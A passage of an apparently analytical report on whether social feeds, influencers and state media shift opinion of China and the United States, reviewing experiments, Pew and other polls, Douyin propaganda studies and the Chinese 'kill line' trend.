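The monkey clip is a reason not to trust the ranking too far. Each person saw several clips, so a harmless one could rank badly because of the clips shown before it. Incerti and colleagues report that the four worst clips remain statistically significant under their strictest correction for testing many videos at once, but that correction seems to cover only the 15 clips they list. Correcting for all 89 state media clips in the experiment would leave only the monkey clip significant. Correcting for all 67 influencer clips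 would still leave 10 of the 15 best ones significant, so the evidence about what works is firmer than the evidence about what backfires.

Americans may have disliked the message or its source. Unlike the influencers' clips, the state media clips carried a label. In a 2022 experiment with Americans, *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* found that Twitter's labels for state outlets did not affect whether people believed false claims, apparently because few people noticed the labels. That makes the message the more likely cause, though a label might be harder to miss on a video.

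### Chinese state media in 19 countries

Chinese state media has done much better elsewhere. Daniel Mattingly, Trevor Incerti and colleagues tested it in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), a randomised experiment in 19 countries. More than 6,000 people took part, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the news site Domino Theory, one group watched four videos from China's state broadcaster CGTN, another watched four from American government broadcasters such as Voice of America, a third watched two of each, and a control group watched nature videos.

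In the control group, 16% preferred China's political model to the American one, compared with 54% of people who watched the Chinese videos, according to The Diplomat (2024). American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 percentage points, but support started at 84%, so it had little room to rise. When people saw both countries' videos, support for China's system rose by less than 10 percentage points, according to *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a brief from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford. That result is the closest to real life, because few people outside China hear only from Beijing.

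Differences in the clips and the audience could both explain why state media persuaded people in this study but put them off in the TikTok one. CGTN's videos mostly presented the Chinese government as competent and responsive, whereas many of the TikTok clips that did badly criticised America to American viewers, who have more reason to take offence than viewers in a third country.

Experiments that make people watch can also overstate the effect, because outside the experiment people choose what to watch. Incerti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Naoki Egami and colleagues, which found that the people CGTN persuades most are the least likely to watch it, while its willing viewers already like China. Suppose 10 people in 100 would choose to watch, and watching would not change their opinion. The other 90 would each move 0.2 points if made to watch. An experiment that made all 100 watch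 would find an average effect of 0.18 points, but nobody's opinion would change if they could choose.

Influencers may avoid this problem. People who were free to skip watched 28% of the average influencer clip and 27% of the average state media clip, compared with 20% of the average entertainment clip. But the researchers had put the China clips in the feed, so people didn't have to look for them. Viewers under 30, the heaviest users of the real TikTok, watched only 19% of the average influencer clip.

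Mattingly worked on all three of these studies, so they are not independent confirmations of each other.

### Experiments that lasted weeks

Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, tested a longer exposure during Taiwan's January 2020 presidential election. The China Times is a Taiwanese news group whose owner has large business interests in mainland China, and its coverage favours Beijing. Kao gave a random half of participants access to a website with the group's political news for the last two weeks of the campaign. The others got a website with the group's entertainment news or no website. People who read for an average of three minutes a day earned a bonus of about $5.

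Only about half of those given a website opened it. Kao counted everyone who was given one, as an intent-to-treat estimate requires. Access to the political news raised the chance of switching to Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred, by 12 percentage points. It also improved views of China by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Fewer than half of the 2,077 participants answered the final survey. When Kao assumed that the website had no effect on those who dropped out, the effects shrank but did not disappear.

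Readers came to see China as less of a threat, but they were no more likely to expect it to overtake the United States as a superpower. The coverage therefore seems to have changed their perception of China's intent but not of its capability, whereas the TikTok influencers affected perceived capability more clearly than perceived intent. Taiwanese voters constantly hear about China's strength, so their views of it may be hard to change.

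The coverage's effect depended heavily on voters' existing views. It moved voters without a party and those friendly to Beijing. Among voters sceptical of China, it won Han no support, and there was some evidence that it worsened their opinion of China. Incerti and colleagues found little difference between Americans by age, education or left-right politics, but their published comparisons don't separate people who already distrusted China from those who didn't.

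Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report a seven-week experiment on X's ranked feed in which no experimenter chose the content. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their answers about the war also moved 0.12 standard deviations towards the Kremlin's position. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

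This is the best evidence that an ordinary feed can change opinions about a conflict involving a rival power. The feed shifted Americans towards the rival's side, so the result doesn't support the idea that feeds always make rivals look worse. The comparison includes fewer than 1,200 people, and the true drop in support for Zelensky could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points.

### Studies that found little or nothing

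Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 Americans on a copy of YouTube. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some people got three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two. The three-to-one mix changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Only two of its effects on opinion were statistically significant, and they were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

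The difference between the menus was small, however. The lopsided one raised the share of videos that matched people's own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives, which is at most half a video over four choices. Changing the first video had a slightly clearer effect. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up a little more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, but only when the recommendations that followed were lopsided too. In the fourth experiment, videos that grew steadily more extreme persuaded people no better than videos that stayed at the same level of partisanship.

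Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. In the month before the election, the average user's feed had about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The average overstates what most users saw, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, saw about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

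The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. Exposure wasn't random, so this is a correlation and could hide a small effect. The finding also covers only Twitter. But if the posts had influenced many people, those who saw the most should have changed more than everyone else, and they didn't.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people saw | Compared with | Effect on opinion |
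|---|---|---|---|
| Incerti and colleagues | Four minutes of pro-China clips | Unrelated videos | Influencers improved China's image, state media worsened it |
| Mattingly and colleagues | Four CGTN videos | Nature videos | Large rise in preference for China's political model |
| Kao | Two weeks of pro-Beijing news | Entertainment news or nothing | Better view of China, except among sceptics |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks of X's ranked feed | Chronological feed | Modest shift towards the Kremlin's position on Ukraine |
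| Liu and colleagues | About 23 minutes of lopsided recommendations | Balanced recommendations | Almost none |
| Eady and colleagues | Russian posts over about eight months | Users who saw fewer of them | No meaningful link |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what each one compared. The experiments with the clearest effects compared content about China with unrelated content. Liu and colleagues instead compared two groups that both watched political videos on the same subject. Their result suggests that slightly tilting a feed has little effect, though the videos themselves could still be persuasive.

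People are also easier to persuade on topics they haven't thought much about. Most Americans have heard the arguments over gun control many times, but far fewer have heard anyone explain Chinese electric cars. A short video can be most of what they know about the cars. In Taiwan, the effects were larger among voters who paid little attention to politics.

The experiments also ensure that participants see the content, which real campaigns usually can't do. A participant in the TikTok study saw more pro-China clips in four minutes than many users may see in a month. The results therefore show what such videos could do if people watched them. When most people hardly see the posts, as in the Russian campaign, the effect can be very small.

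About 37% of Americans use TikTok. If all of them watched the same two minutes of influencer clips and the effect lasted, average favourability across the country would rise by about 0.08 on the four-point scale (0.37 × 0.21). That rise would show up in a large poll, but most people's views would not change.

### How long the effects last

Incerti and colleagues surveyed people right after the videos, as did Liu and colleagues. Kao surveyed people the day after the election, just after their access to the website ended. None of these studies shows how much of the change remained a month later.

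Other research suggests that part of the effect lasts. Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao reported in 2022 that nationalist videos raised Chinese viewers' hostility towards foreigners for up to a week. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that about two-fifths of the effect of chatbot conversations about British political issues remained after a month. If the effect of influencer clips faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.21 to about 0.08 within a month. It could easily fade faster, because a video demands less attention than a conversation.

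The X experiment suggests how a feed could have a lasting effect even if users don't remember any particular post. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. People who moved off it kept following the accounts they had found there, and their opinions did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the two groups may differ in other ways, because the chronological users had deliberately turned the ranking off. If this explanation is right, one persuasive clip matters less than whether the viewer follows the account.

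Repeated exposure won't necessarily increase the effect. Regular readers of the China Times, whom Kao surveyed but kept out of the experiment, showed a smaller improvement in their view of China than the newcomers did, and it could have been due to chance. The regular readers may already have learned most of what they could from the coverage. Incerti and colleagues also suggest that their videos might have less effect if everyone were seeing them.

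### Propaganda written by AI

The best-known test of AI-written propaganda used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Josh Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with a set of propaganda claims, mostly about American conduct in the Middle East. Agreement rose to 47% among people who read real covert propaganda from foreign campaigns and to almost 44% among those who read articles by GPT-3. Today's models write far better, so they can probably write articles at least as persuasive as those by human propagandists.

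Every participant in that experiment saw the article, but the Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT could not ensure that people saw their content. The experiment also tested only text, so it does not show whether an AI-generated video of a robot army would persuade people as much as a real video.

### Threatening images remain untested

The clearest results in these experiments come from content that flatters a country, but the race narrative depends on content that makes a rival look dangerous. No published experiment seems to have shown threatening images of a rival's AI to randomly chosen people and then measured how strong and how hostile they thought the rival was.

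A few studies come close to testing how images of a rival nation affect support for an arms race. Mattingly and Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China real clips from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The nationalist messages in the clips increased anger and hostility towards foreigners, but not support for the Communist Party. The research firm NSI (2021) found that propaganda from America's rivals lowered people's opinion of the United States and their trust in it in Taiwan and southeastern Europe. The United States and its rivals were competing for influence in these places, so the results concern lost trust between friendly countries rather than fear of an enemy. NSI's report also urges the US military to invest more in messaging.

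The closest example in the TikTok experiment is the clip of Chinese troops in Moscow. It lowered favourability by about 0.25, but the researchers published no estimate of its effect on whether people saw China as an enemy. State media as a whole had no clear effect on that view.

A frightening video does not necessarily have the opposite effect of a flattering one. Frightening news might have a stronger effect because people pay more attention to danger, or a weaker one because people who already consider China an enemy can't become much more hostile. A clip of armed robots could also raise perceived capability and worsen perceived intent at once, which none of the flattering clips did.

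Researchers could test this without much difficulty by putting the fake robot videos of February 2026, or the paid influencers' warnings about Chinese AI, into the same TikTok copy and comparing their effects with those of unrelated clips. They would need to ask viewers about the rival's capability and hostility separately, and ask again a month later. For now, the claim that alarming content makes a rival look more dangerous is plausible but rests mostly on studies of other questions.

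## How American and world opinion of China has changed

Flattering videos can make people view China more favourably in an experiment. If such videos, or the warnings that compete with them, were changing many minds, national polls should have moved too. Since 2023, polls have mostly moved in China's favour. It has become more popular in the United States and many other countries, and fewer Americans call it an enemy, but the reasons for this shift are harder to establish.

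### Americans since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked its online panel the same questions about China for several years. The table uses Silver and Clancy's figures, which count independents with the party they lean towards. Favourability is the share of people with a positive opinion of a country. For the other question, people choose whether China is a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States.

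| Spring survey | Favourable: all | Republicans | Democrats | Enemy: all | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21% | 13% | 25% | 34% | 53% | 20% |
| 2022 | 16% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| 2023 | 14% | 10% | 18% | 38% | 53% | 27% |
| 2024 | 16% | 9% | 21% | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| 2025 | 21% | 16% | 26% | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| 2026 | 27% | 18% | 34% | 28% (January) | 44% | 14% |

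The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of China nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, and the share calling it an enemy fell by a third in under two years. But each comparison starts from that measure's worst year on record. Since 2021, the favourable share has risen by 6 points and the share calling China an enemy has fallen by 6. Most Americans, 71%, still have an unfavourable opinion of China.

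The share of Americans who call China an enemy also fluctuates. It fell from 35% in January 2022 to 25% two months later, dropping 10 points in both parties. Russia invaded Ukraine in between, which may have made China look mild by comparison. By spring 2023 the share was 38%. A war elsewhere can apparently shift it by almost as much as the whole recent decline.

In older telephone surveys, 52% of Americans viewed China favourably in 2011 and 38% did in 2018. People seem to give warmer answers by phone. In March 2020, 27% of phone respondents viewed China favourably, compared with 19% of the online panel, so comparing the 2018 and 2026 figures exaggerates the decline in favourable views.

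Age divides Americans almost as much as party does. In 2026, 34% of adults under 50 liked China, compared with 19% of those aged 50 and over. Among Republicans, 55% of the older group and 32% of the younger group called China an enemy. Among Democrats, the two age groups differed by 8 points.

### The rest of the world

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In 25 countries, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. The US was viewed more favourably in India, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea, Israel and Poland. In the other five countries, the results were too close to show which was viewed more favourably.

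Pew has surveyed 20 of these countries every year since 2023, so adding friendlier countries to the list can't explain the change. The table gives the median for those 20 countries.

| Median of 20 countries | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the US | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
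| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

The United States went from leading China by 26 points in public opinion to trailing it by 10. Worsening views of the United States account for 22 points of that 36-point swing, and improving views of China account for the other 14. China gained 13 of its 14 points after 2024.

In *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Huang (2026) concludes that the reversal came more from a fall in America's favourability than from a rise in China's. The medians support this, but Canada, one of Huang's examples, does not. For Canada and Sweden, Huang compares the fall in the share who call the United States a reliable partner with the rise in the share who like China. On favourability alone, the US lost 36 points in Sweden and China gained 15,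 which fits Huang's conclusion. In Canada, the US lost 24 points and China gained 30, rising from 14% to 44%.

China's neighbours are the main exception. Only 11% of Japanese adults like China, and 76% of Filipinos named it as the greatest threat to their country, according to *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026). At least eight in ten people in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines worry about China's territorial disputes. Pleasant videos probably do less to improve opinions of China where people think it might take a disputed island.

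The trend may not last. Huang cites an annual survey in Southeast Asia that asks people whether they would side with China or the United States if they had to choose. Respondents favored China in 2024, the United States in 2025 and China again in 2026, each time by a few points. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that trust in both powers was falling.

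### Who people think is ahead in AI

In 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI. In 11 of the countries, more people saw China than the United States as the leader (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Politico). The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. In Germany, only 23% put the US ahead.

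These are probably leads rather than majorities. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* described "a clear majority" for China in all 11 countries. But Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reports that at least 40% of people in Canada, Britain and France chose China, which is enough to lead a poll when many people are unsure.

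The same people were wary of Chinese AI. Public First calculated net trust in each country's AI models, meaning the share who trusted them minus the share who distrusted them. Japan scored highest at +22, followed by the United States at +16, while China scored −8. Much of the world therefore seems to see Chinese AI as capable but not trustworthy, although Public First did not poll anyone in China.

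China's reputation for AI may have grown, but this is less certain because one poll can't show a trend. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from March, found that people in Canada, Germany, France and Britain thought China led in advanced technologies, including AI. Public First also ran that poll, so it isn't an independent check.

Americans' broader views of China's strength have barely changed. According to Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* (2025), 38% called China the world's top economic power in both 2023 and 2025. The share calling it the top military power fell from 19% in 2022 to 14%, while the share who thought its global influence was growing rose slightly, from 66% to 73%.

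In the Public First poll, 51% of American respondents thought the US was ahead in AI and 24% thought China was, according to Chen. The remaining quarter chose neither, so different wording could give quite different shares.

People's answers about AI may partly reflect how they feel about the US and China. Majorities in Japan and India put the US ahead in AI, and these are among the few countries where people like the US much more than they like China. Most people have no way of comparing AI models and may name the country that impresses them.

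### Could TikTok explain the American change?

If the 37% of Americans who use TikTok accounted for the whole 13-point rise in favourability towards China since 2023, favourability among them would have had to rise by about 35 points (13 ÷ 0.37). If they started at the national figure of 14%, about half of them would now view China favourably.

That is more than one would expect from the viewing experiments. Four minutes of pro-China influencer clips moved people by an average of 0.21 steps on a four-step scale. If every step had taken someone from an unfavourable opinion to a favourable one, the rise would be 21 points among users, or 8 points nationally. But some people would only have moved from very unfavourable to somewhat unfavourable, which doesn't change the share with a favourable opinion. Months of viewing could have a larger effect than four minutes, but few users are likely to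 see clips about China at anything like that rate.

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Critical of China’s Global Role* (2023) reports that 23% of American adults under 30 liked China, as did 17% of those aged 30 to 49, 9% of those aged 50 to 64 and 8% of those aged 65 and over. Among all adults under 50, the share was about 19%. If, for illustration, half of adults under 50 and a fifth of older adults use TikTok, then about 36% of all adults use it.

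| Rise in favourability, 2023 to 2026 | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| If only TikTok users changed | 18 points | 7 points |
| If everyone changed equally | 13 points | 13 points |
| What happened | about 15 points | about 10 points |

The pattern falls between the two predictions. Each of these figures could be off by around 3 points because of sampling error, so TikTok could have caused some of the change among younger people. It is hard to credit TikTok with the whole 13-point change, because older adults, who are a little under half of the adult population, contributed roughly 5 of those points.

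Older Americans could have seen the same train videos outside TikTok, though. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that majorities of every age group use YouTube and Facebook. Huang points to "Chinamaxxing", a trend in which young Westerners take up Chinese habits such as drinking hot water and watch livestreams from Chinese trains. It has spread on several platforms, alongside successful Chinese products such as the game *Black Myth: Wukong* and Labubu dolls. None of this requires a biased algorithm, since people may like China more because it now makes more things they like.

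If feeds were the main cause, young people should be warmer towards China than older people nearly everywhere. They are in most countries, but Silver and colleagues note that this was already true long before the recent rise. Older people are warmer in South Korea, where 35% of those aged 50 and over like China, against 21% of those aged 18 to 34, and in Hungary, where the figures are 58% and 44%.

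### The pandemic, tariffs and presidents

Some of the improvement may be due to the end of the pandemic. *Americans are changing their minds about China* (Yeung, 2026) contrasts the new figures with the pandemic years, when anti-Asian hate crimes in the United States rose sharply. In Italy, favourability towards China rose from 31% in 2022 to 51% in 2026.

Covid-19 doesn't explain the timing of these changes very well. American favourability dropped from 38% to 26% between the spring of 2018 and the spring of 2019, during the first trade war and before Covid-19. It reached its lowest point in 2023, when the emergency was nearly over. That year 62% of Americans called China's partnership with Russia a very serious problem, and 47% said the same about tensions over Taiwan. Across Pew's 20 countries, views of China hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. If fading memories of the virus were the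 main cause of the recovery, it should have begun sooner.

American foreign policy better explains the change outside the United States. Views of China began to improve quickly as Trump returned to office and views of the US worsened. Canadians and Mexicans, whose countries were the first targets of Trump's new tariffs alongside China, now like China better than the United States. Respondents in Politico's March poll also tended to see China as the more dependable partner, and the report attributed their disappointment with the US to Trump's decisions. This is only a correlation, and Chinese goods were also improving over the same period. But the median for the United States fell by 18 points in two years, and no plausible change in people's feeds would cause that in so many countries at once.

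In the United States, the share of people who call China an enemy fell by 14 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats between 2024 and 2025. Over the next year it fell by 1 point among Republicans and 8 among Democrats. For a feed that gradually made China look better to explain these declines, it would have had to influence mostly Republicans in the first year and mostly Democrats in the second.

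Most of the Republican shift had already happened by March 2025, while Trump was raising tariffs on China and before he met Xi in the South Korean city of Busan in October 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026. Republicans' opinions hardly changed after Busan. This timing gives little support to the leader-driven view, which would predict that Republicans followed Trump as he moved away from his first administration's labelling of China as an enemy.

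Republicans may instead have felt safer because their own party was in power. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who named the United States as the world's top economy rose from 46% to 58%, while the share of Democrats who did so fell from 52% to 40%. Both groups were judging the same economy, so their answers must partly reflect who was in the White House. If people's sense of their country's strength depends on which party holds the presidency, their sense of how dangerous a rival is will depend on it too.

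Dislike of Trump's policies could explain much of the later change among Democrats. In March 2025, 80% of them thought higher tariffs on China would harm the United States. A year later, only 11% trusted Trump to make good decisions about China. People who think their own government started the quarrel have less reason to blame the other side. Democrats may also have seen more friendly content about China, and annual polls can't separate the two effects.

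### Media habits and views of China

Older research found that people's media habits are related to their opinions of China. For *News exposure and Americans’ perceptions of China in 2019 and 2021*, Tang and Willnat (2023) surveyed 1,250 Americans in May 2019 and another 1,237 in March 2021. They concluded that partisan and social media use predicted opinions better than mainstream news use did. Watching network television news, for example, did not consistently predict opinions.

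TikTok use was associated with warmer views of China in both years. In 2021, each step up a four-step scale of TikTok use was associated with a rating of China about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale, after Tang and Willnat adjusted for age, party, other media and personal traits. Use of Facebook, Twitter and other social media was also associated with warmer views, but less strongly.

In 2021, each extra day a week that people watched Fox News was associated with 0.08 points more worry about China as a military threat, so daily viewers were about half a point more worried than people who never watched. Yet Fox viewers gave China much the same overall rating as everyone else. TikTok users liked China more but weren't consistently less worried about it. Liking a country and fearing it seem to be partly separate, as the experiment with state media clips also suggested.

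As with the Rutgers survey, these links could arise because people choose media that suit their existing views. Tang and Willnat measured media use and opinions at the same time and surveyed different people in each year, so they couldn't see whether anyone changed their mind after joining TikTok. Closeness to Chinese values was a stronger predictor than TikTok use, which suggests that many people's opinions came from somewhere other than the app. The average rating of China fell from 3.25 to 2.75 between the two surveys, but average TikTok use stayed the same, so a change in TikTok use doesn't explain the fall.

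Tang and Willnat blame Trump and conservative media for much of the fall. Republicans' rating of China dropped from 3.46 to 2.41, while Democrats' dropped only from 3.35 to 3.16. The Republican drop may be overstated. Republicans in this study liked China more than Democrats did in May 2019, but in Pew's survey that spring, 20% of Republicans liked China, compared with 30% of Democrats. Tang and Willnat recruited from a commercial online panel, which may have included Republicans who were unusually friendly to China. In both sources, Republicans had turned against China by 2021.

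### Can feeds be inflating the threat if fear is falling?

Fewer Americans call China an enemy than in 2024, and the share naming it as the country that poses the greatest threat to the United States fell from 50% in 2023 to 42% in 2025. These polls contradict the simplest version of the inflated-threat view, which is that Americans are growing more afraid of China because of what they are shown. Hostility is highest among older Republicans, but the share of Republicans who call China an enemy has dropped 15 points, so it would be difficult to argue that alarming content is increasing hostility even in this group.

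Warnings may still have kept hostility higher than it would otherwise have been, and an effect of a point or two would not be visible in a 14-point fall. Pew carried out its two surveys in January and March, so the results are little evidence of whether the paid videos about Chinese AI that came to light in the spring of 2026 changed opinion.

China's gains in these polls did not come mainly from heavy users of Chinese apps, and its gains abroad came while the United States was quarrelling with its friends. This weakens the argument, which people who hold the hidden-threat view could make, that the polls show Beijing's image-making succeeding. Flattering videos may still have helped, and the quarrels probably made viewers more receptive to them.

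Less hostility toward China also doesn't make the race narrative harder to promote, because people can support racing a country they don't hate. The share of Americans calling China a competitor rose from 56% to 60% between 2025 and 2026, as some of those who had called it an enemy changed their answer. A public that sees China as a capable competitor rather than an enemy might find "we must win" more appealing than "we must defend ourselves", and companies asking for faster AI development can use either argument.

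## What Chinese audiences see and think of the United States

Americans have warmed to China since 2023, but few Chinese people think well of the United States. In a spring 2025 telephone poll, 17% called it a friend of China and 83% said it was not. Chinese opinion matters to an AI race because whether each country races depends partly on what it expects of the other. Researchers know less about what Chinese people see of America than about what Americans see of China, and the Chinese polls are harder to interpret.

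### How images of America reach Chinese users

China's government blocks Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, so most people see America through Chinese apps and news outlets. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 people by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. About 81% said they learned about other countries from news media and 70% from social media.

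Like American apps, Chinese apps rank posts to hold users' attention, but within limits that the state sets. Regulations in force since March 2022 require companies to feature content that fits "mainstream values" prominently on front pages and trending lists. Censors also delete posts, but The Atlantic's *What Trump's America Looks Like From China* reports that the authorities tend to leave criticism of other countries alone and give prominent nationalists extra leeway. A creator can therefore chase views by attacking America at little risk, while censors might delete a similar video about a Chinese city.

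Control over ranking doesn't guarantee an audience. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media* that the People's Daily has more than 100 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X, but not all of them see each post. If Douyin pushed the same official video at everyone, many people would swipe past it or spend less time on the app. The Communist Party has responded by making far more videos on far more subjects.

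### Government accounts on Douyin

Lu, Pan and colleagues studied Douyin, which had more than 750 million monthly users in 2023. They collected the 5.14 million videos that 18,684 government and party accounts posted between June 2020 and June 2021. They used software to find copied videos and work out who had posted them first. Five people watched a random sample of 18,571 videos and sorted them by subject.

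The police and other security bodies ran 6,099 of the accounts, more than state media did. Only about 10% of local accounts' videos copied something from a central account. Central accounts copied local ones more often than the reverse. When a central account and a local one posted matching videos, the local one had posted first 55% of the time. The local videos that central accounts reposted got more likes, comments and shares than the central accounts' own. Central accounts probably chose videos that were already doing well, so this doesn't show that local officials make better videos on average. Lu and colleagues argue that the system is meant to work this way, with thousands of officials trying things and the centre spreading what people like.

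Little of this material seems to be about the United States. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a summary of the study, puts nationalist videos at 11% of the official accounts' output. Another 21% celebrated everyday virtue, such as a bus driver who stopped safely while having a heart attack. The nationalist videos included attacks on foreign countries, but also videos about the war against Japan and Chinese scientific achievements. Among trending videos from ordinary accounts in June 2020, 86% were entertainment or sensational stories and 2.4% were nationalist.

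These figures describe what accounts posted, and the researchers did not count videos about the United States separately. No feed audit of Douyin seems to have measured how often users see such videos. The data also predate the 2025 trade war, which probably gave officials more reason to post about America.

### The "kill line"

The best-documented recent wave of content about American life began in late 2025 with a five-hour video on Bilibili by a Chinese student in Seattle. The student applied the phrase "kill line" to American poverty. In video games, it means the point at which a player is so weak that one more blow is fatal. The student described hungry children knocking on doors at Halloween and injured workers whom hospitals discharged because they could not pay. According to Taipei Times (2026), the video has had more than three million views, and hashtags about the kill line have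 had more than 600 million on Weibo. If each person who saw the hashtags did so ten times, that would be 60 million people, about 4% of China's population.

Yuan's *Why China is suddenly obsessed with American poverty* traces how the phrase "kill line" moved up through Chinese media. The nationalist news site Guancha ran more than a dozen commentaries in under two weeks. By late December, two state newspapers had started "hot topics" about it on Weibo, which usually draw wider attention to a subject. In early January, the party's main theoretical journal, Qiushi, presented the kill line as a structural feature of American capitalism. This matches the upward flow that Lu and colleagues found on Douyin.

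Some of the content was accurate. American homelessness reached a record in 2024, at more than 771,000 people. Other posts exaggerated, for example by claiming that a fine for an unmown lawn could eventually lead to someone losing their house. A state-run account on the app RedNote posted a clip of a homeless man and said he had once earned $450,000 a year in America, but the clip came from an old video about London.

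Chinese users also applied the phrase to their own country. StratNews Global's *From America to Home* describes posts using it to discuss job insecurity and age discrimination in China, which prompted censorship. Censors also deleted an essay by the legal blogger Li Yuchen, who argued that the idea let people condemn a distant system without asking uncomfortable questions about their own lives. *The Double-Edged Sword of Socially-Produced Propaganda*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore treats user-produced nationalism as a risk to the party as well as a help.

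Posts about the "kill line" make America look cruel and fragile, but they have little to do with whether America is hostile to China or ahead in AI. If they change how threatening America seems, they probably do so by making it look less capable. Cai reports in *US 'kill line' shocks Chinese social media as economic woes shatter illusions* that the posts upset a long-held picture of a prosperous America. No one appears to have measured whether they changed opinion more widely.

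### What commenters write

Comments give some idea of how users react to videos about the other country. For *Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, Wei, Li and colleagues searched Douyin and TikTok for 40 terms such as "American Life" and "Chinese Culture". They kept 211,090 comments from Douyin and 127,117 from TikTok accounts registered in the United States, all posted between 2019 and September 2024. A language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each comment. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time for the Chinese comments and 86% for the American ones.

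| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin comments, on the United States | 46% | 43% | 11% |
| TikTok comments, on China | 11% | 47% | 42% |

Most of the negative Chinese comments were criticism or complaints, and the model classed about 4% of all Chinese comments as hateful. Chinese commenters wrote mainly about power, money and technology. One, for example, said Huawei's phones were far ahead. Nearly half of the American comments were about culture and values, and many came from people who liked Chinese songs or were learning Chinese.

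The contrast between the two countries is probably exaggerated. Few Americans viewed China favourably in 2024, so TikTok users who comment on videos about Chinese culture are not typical. On Douyin, moderators may have removed some comments before the researchers saw them. The study also can't show that videos caused the hostility.

Negative comments ranged from 42% in Shaanxi province to 51% in Hunan. Wei and colleagues link hostility to poverty, low internet access and low ethnic diversity, and suggest that people in richer provinces meet a wider range of views. Their evidence for this is shaky. They coded negative comments as 1 and positive ones as 3, so under the usual convention their negative coefficient for income would mean that richer provinces were more hostile. They interpret it the other way, and their conclusion makes both claims in consecutive sentences. Either way the difference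 is tiny, since a coefficient of 0.042 changes the odds of a negative comment by about 4%, which shifts the share of negative comments by about one percentage point.

Survey answers better support the idea that richer people are less hostile. In polls by the nonprofit Carter Center and Emory University, people earning at least 200,000 yuan a year rated the United States at 40 out of 100, against 34 for everyone else. Only 42% of the richest respondents saw it as a security threat. The sample included few such people, and they may be warmer because they have travelled or done business abroad.

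### Polls of Chinese opinion

*Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports those Carter Center and Emory polls. The telephone poll was a joint project of the Carter Center and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) describes its results.

| Poll | Dates and sample | View of the United States |
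|---|---|---|
| Kafura and colleagues | April–June 2025, 1,002 by phone | 83% say it is not a friend of China |
| CISS | July and September 2025, 2,000 online | 2.38 out of 5 for favourability; 79% say it is trying to contain China |
| Zeller and colleagues, pilot | July–August 2025, 1,428 from a survey panel | 37 out of 100; 61% call it a security threat |
| Zeller and colleagues, main survey | October 2025–January 2026, 2,506 from a survey panel | 34 out of 100; 73% call it a security threat |

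Both polls found that Chinese opinion of the United States is poor, but they differ on whether it is improving. CISS's favourability score rose from 1.85 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025. Zeller and colleagues found that the share who saw a security threat rose by 12 points in the second half of 2025, even though most of their main survey took place after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Both findings could be right, since the polls cover different months. Neither change is certain, because CISS added a neutral option in 2025 and adjusted its older figures to match, and Zeller and colleagues treated their summer survey as a trial.

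The United States does worst on perceived intent. Among people who called it a threat, 83% named Taiwan as a reason, 80% named its economic influence and 31% named its political values. The public is divided on its capability. In the phone poll, 37% thought the United States was the stronger economy, 32% chose China and 31% called them equal.

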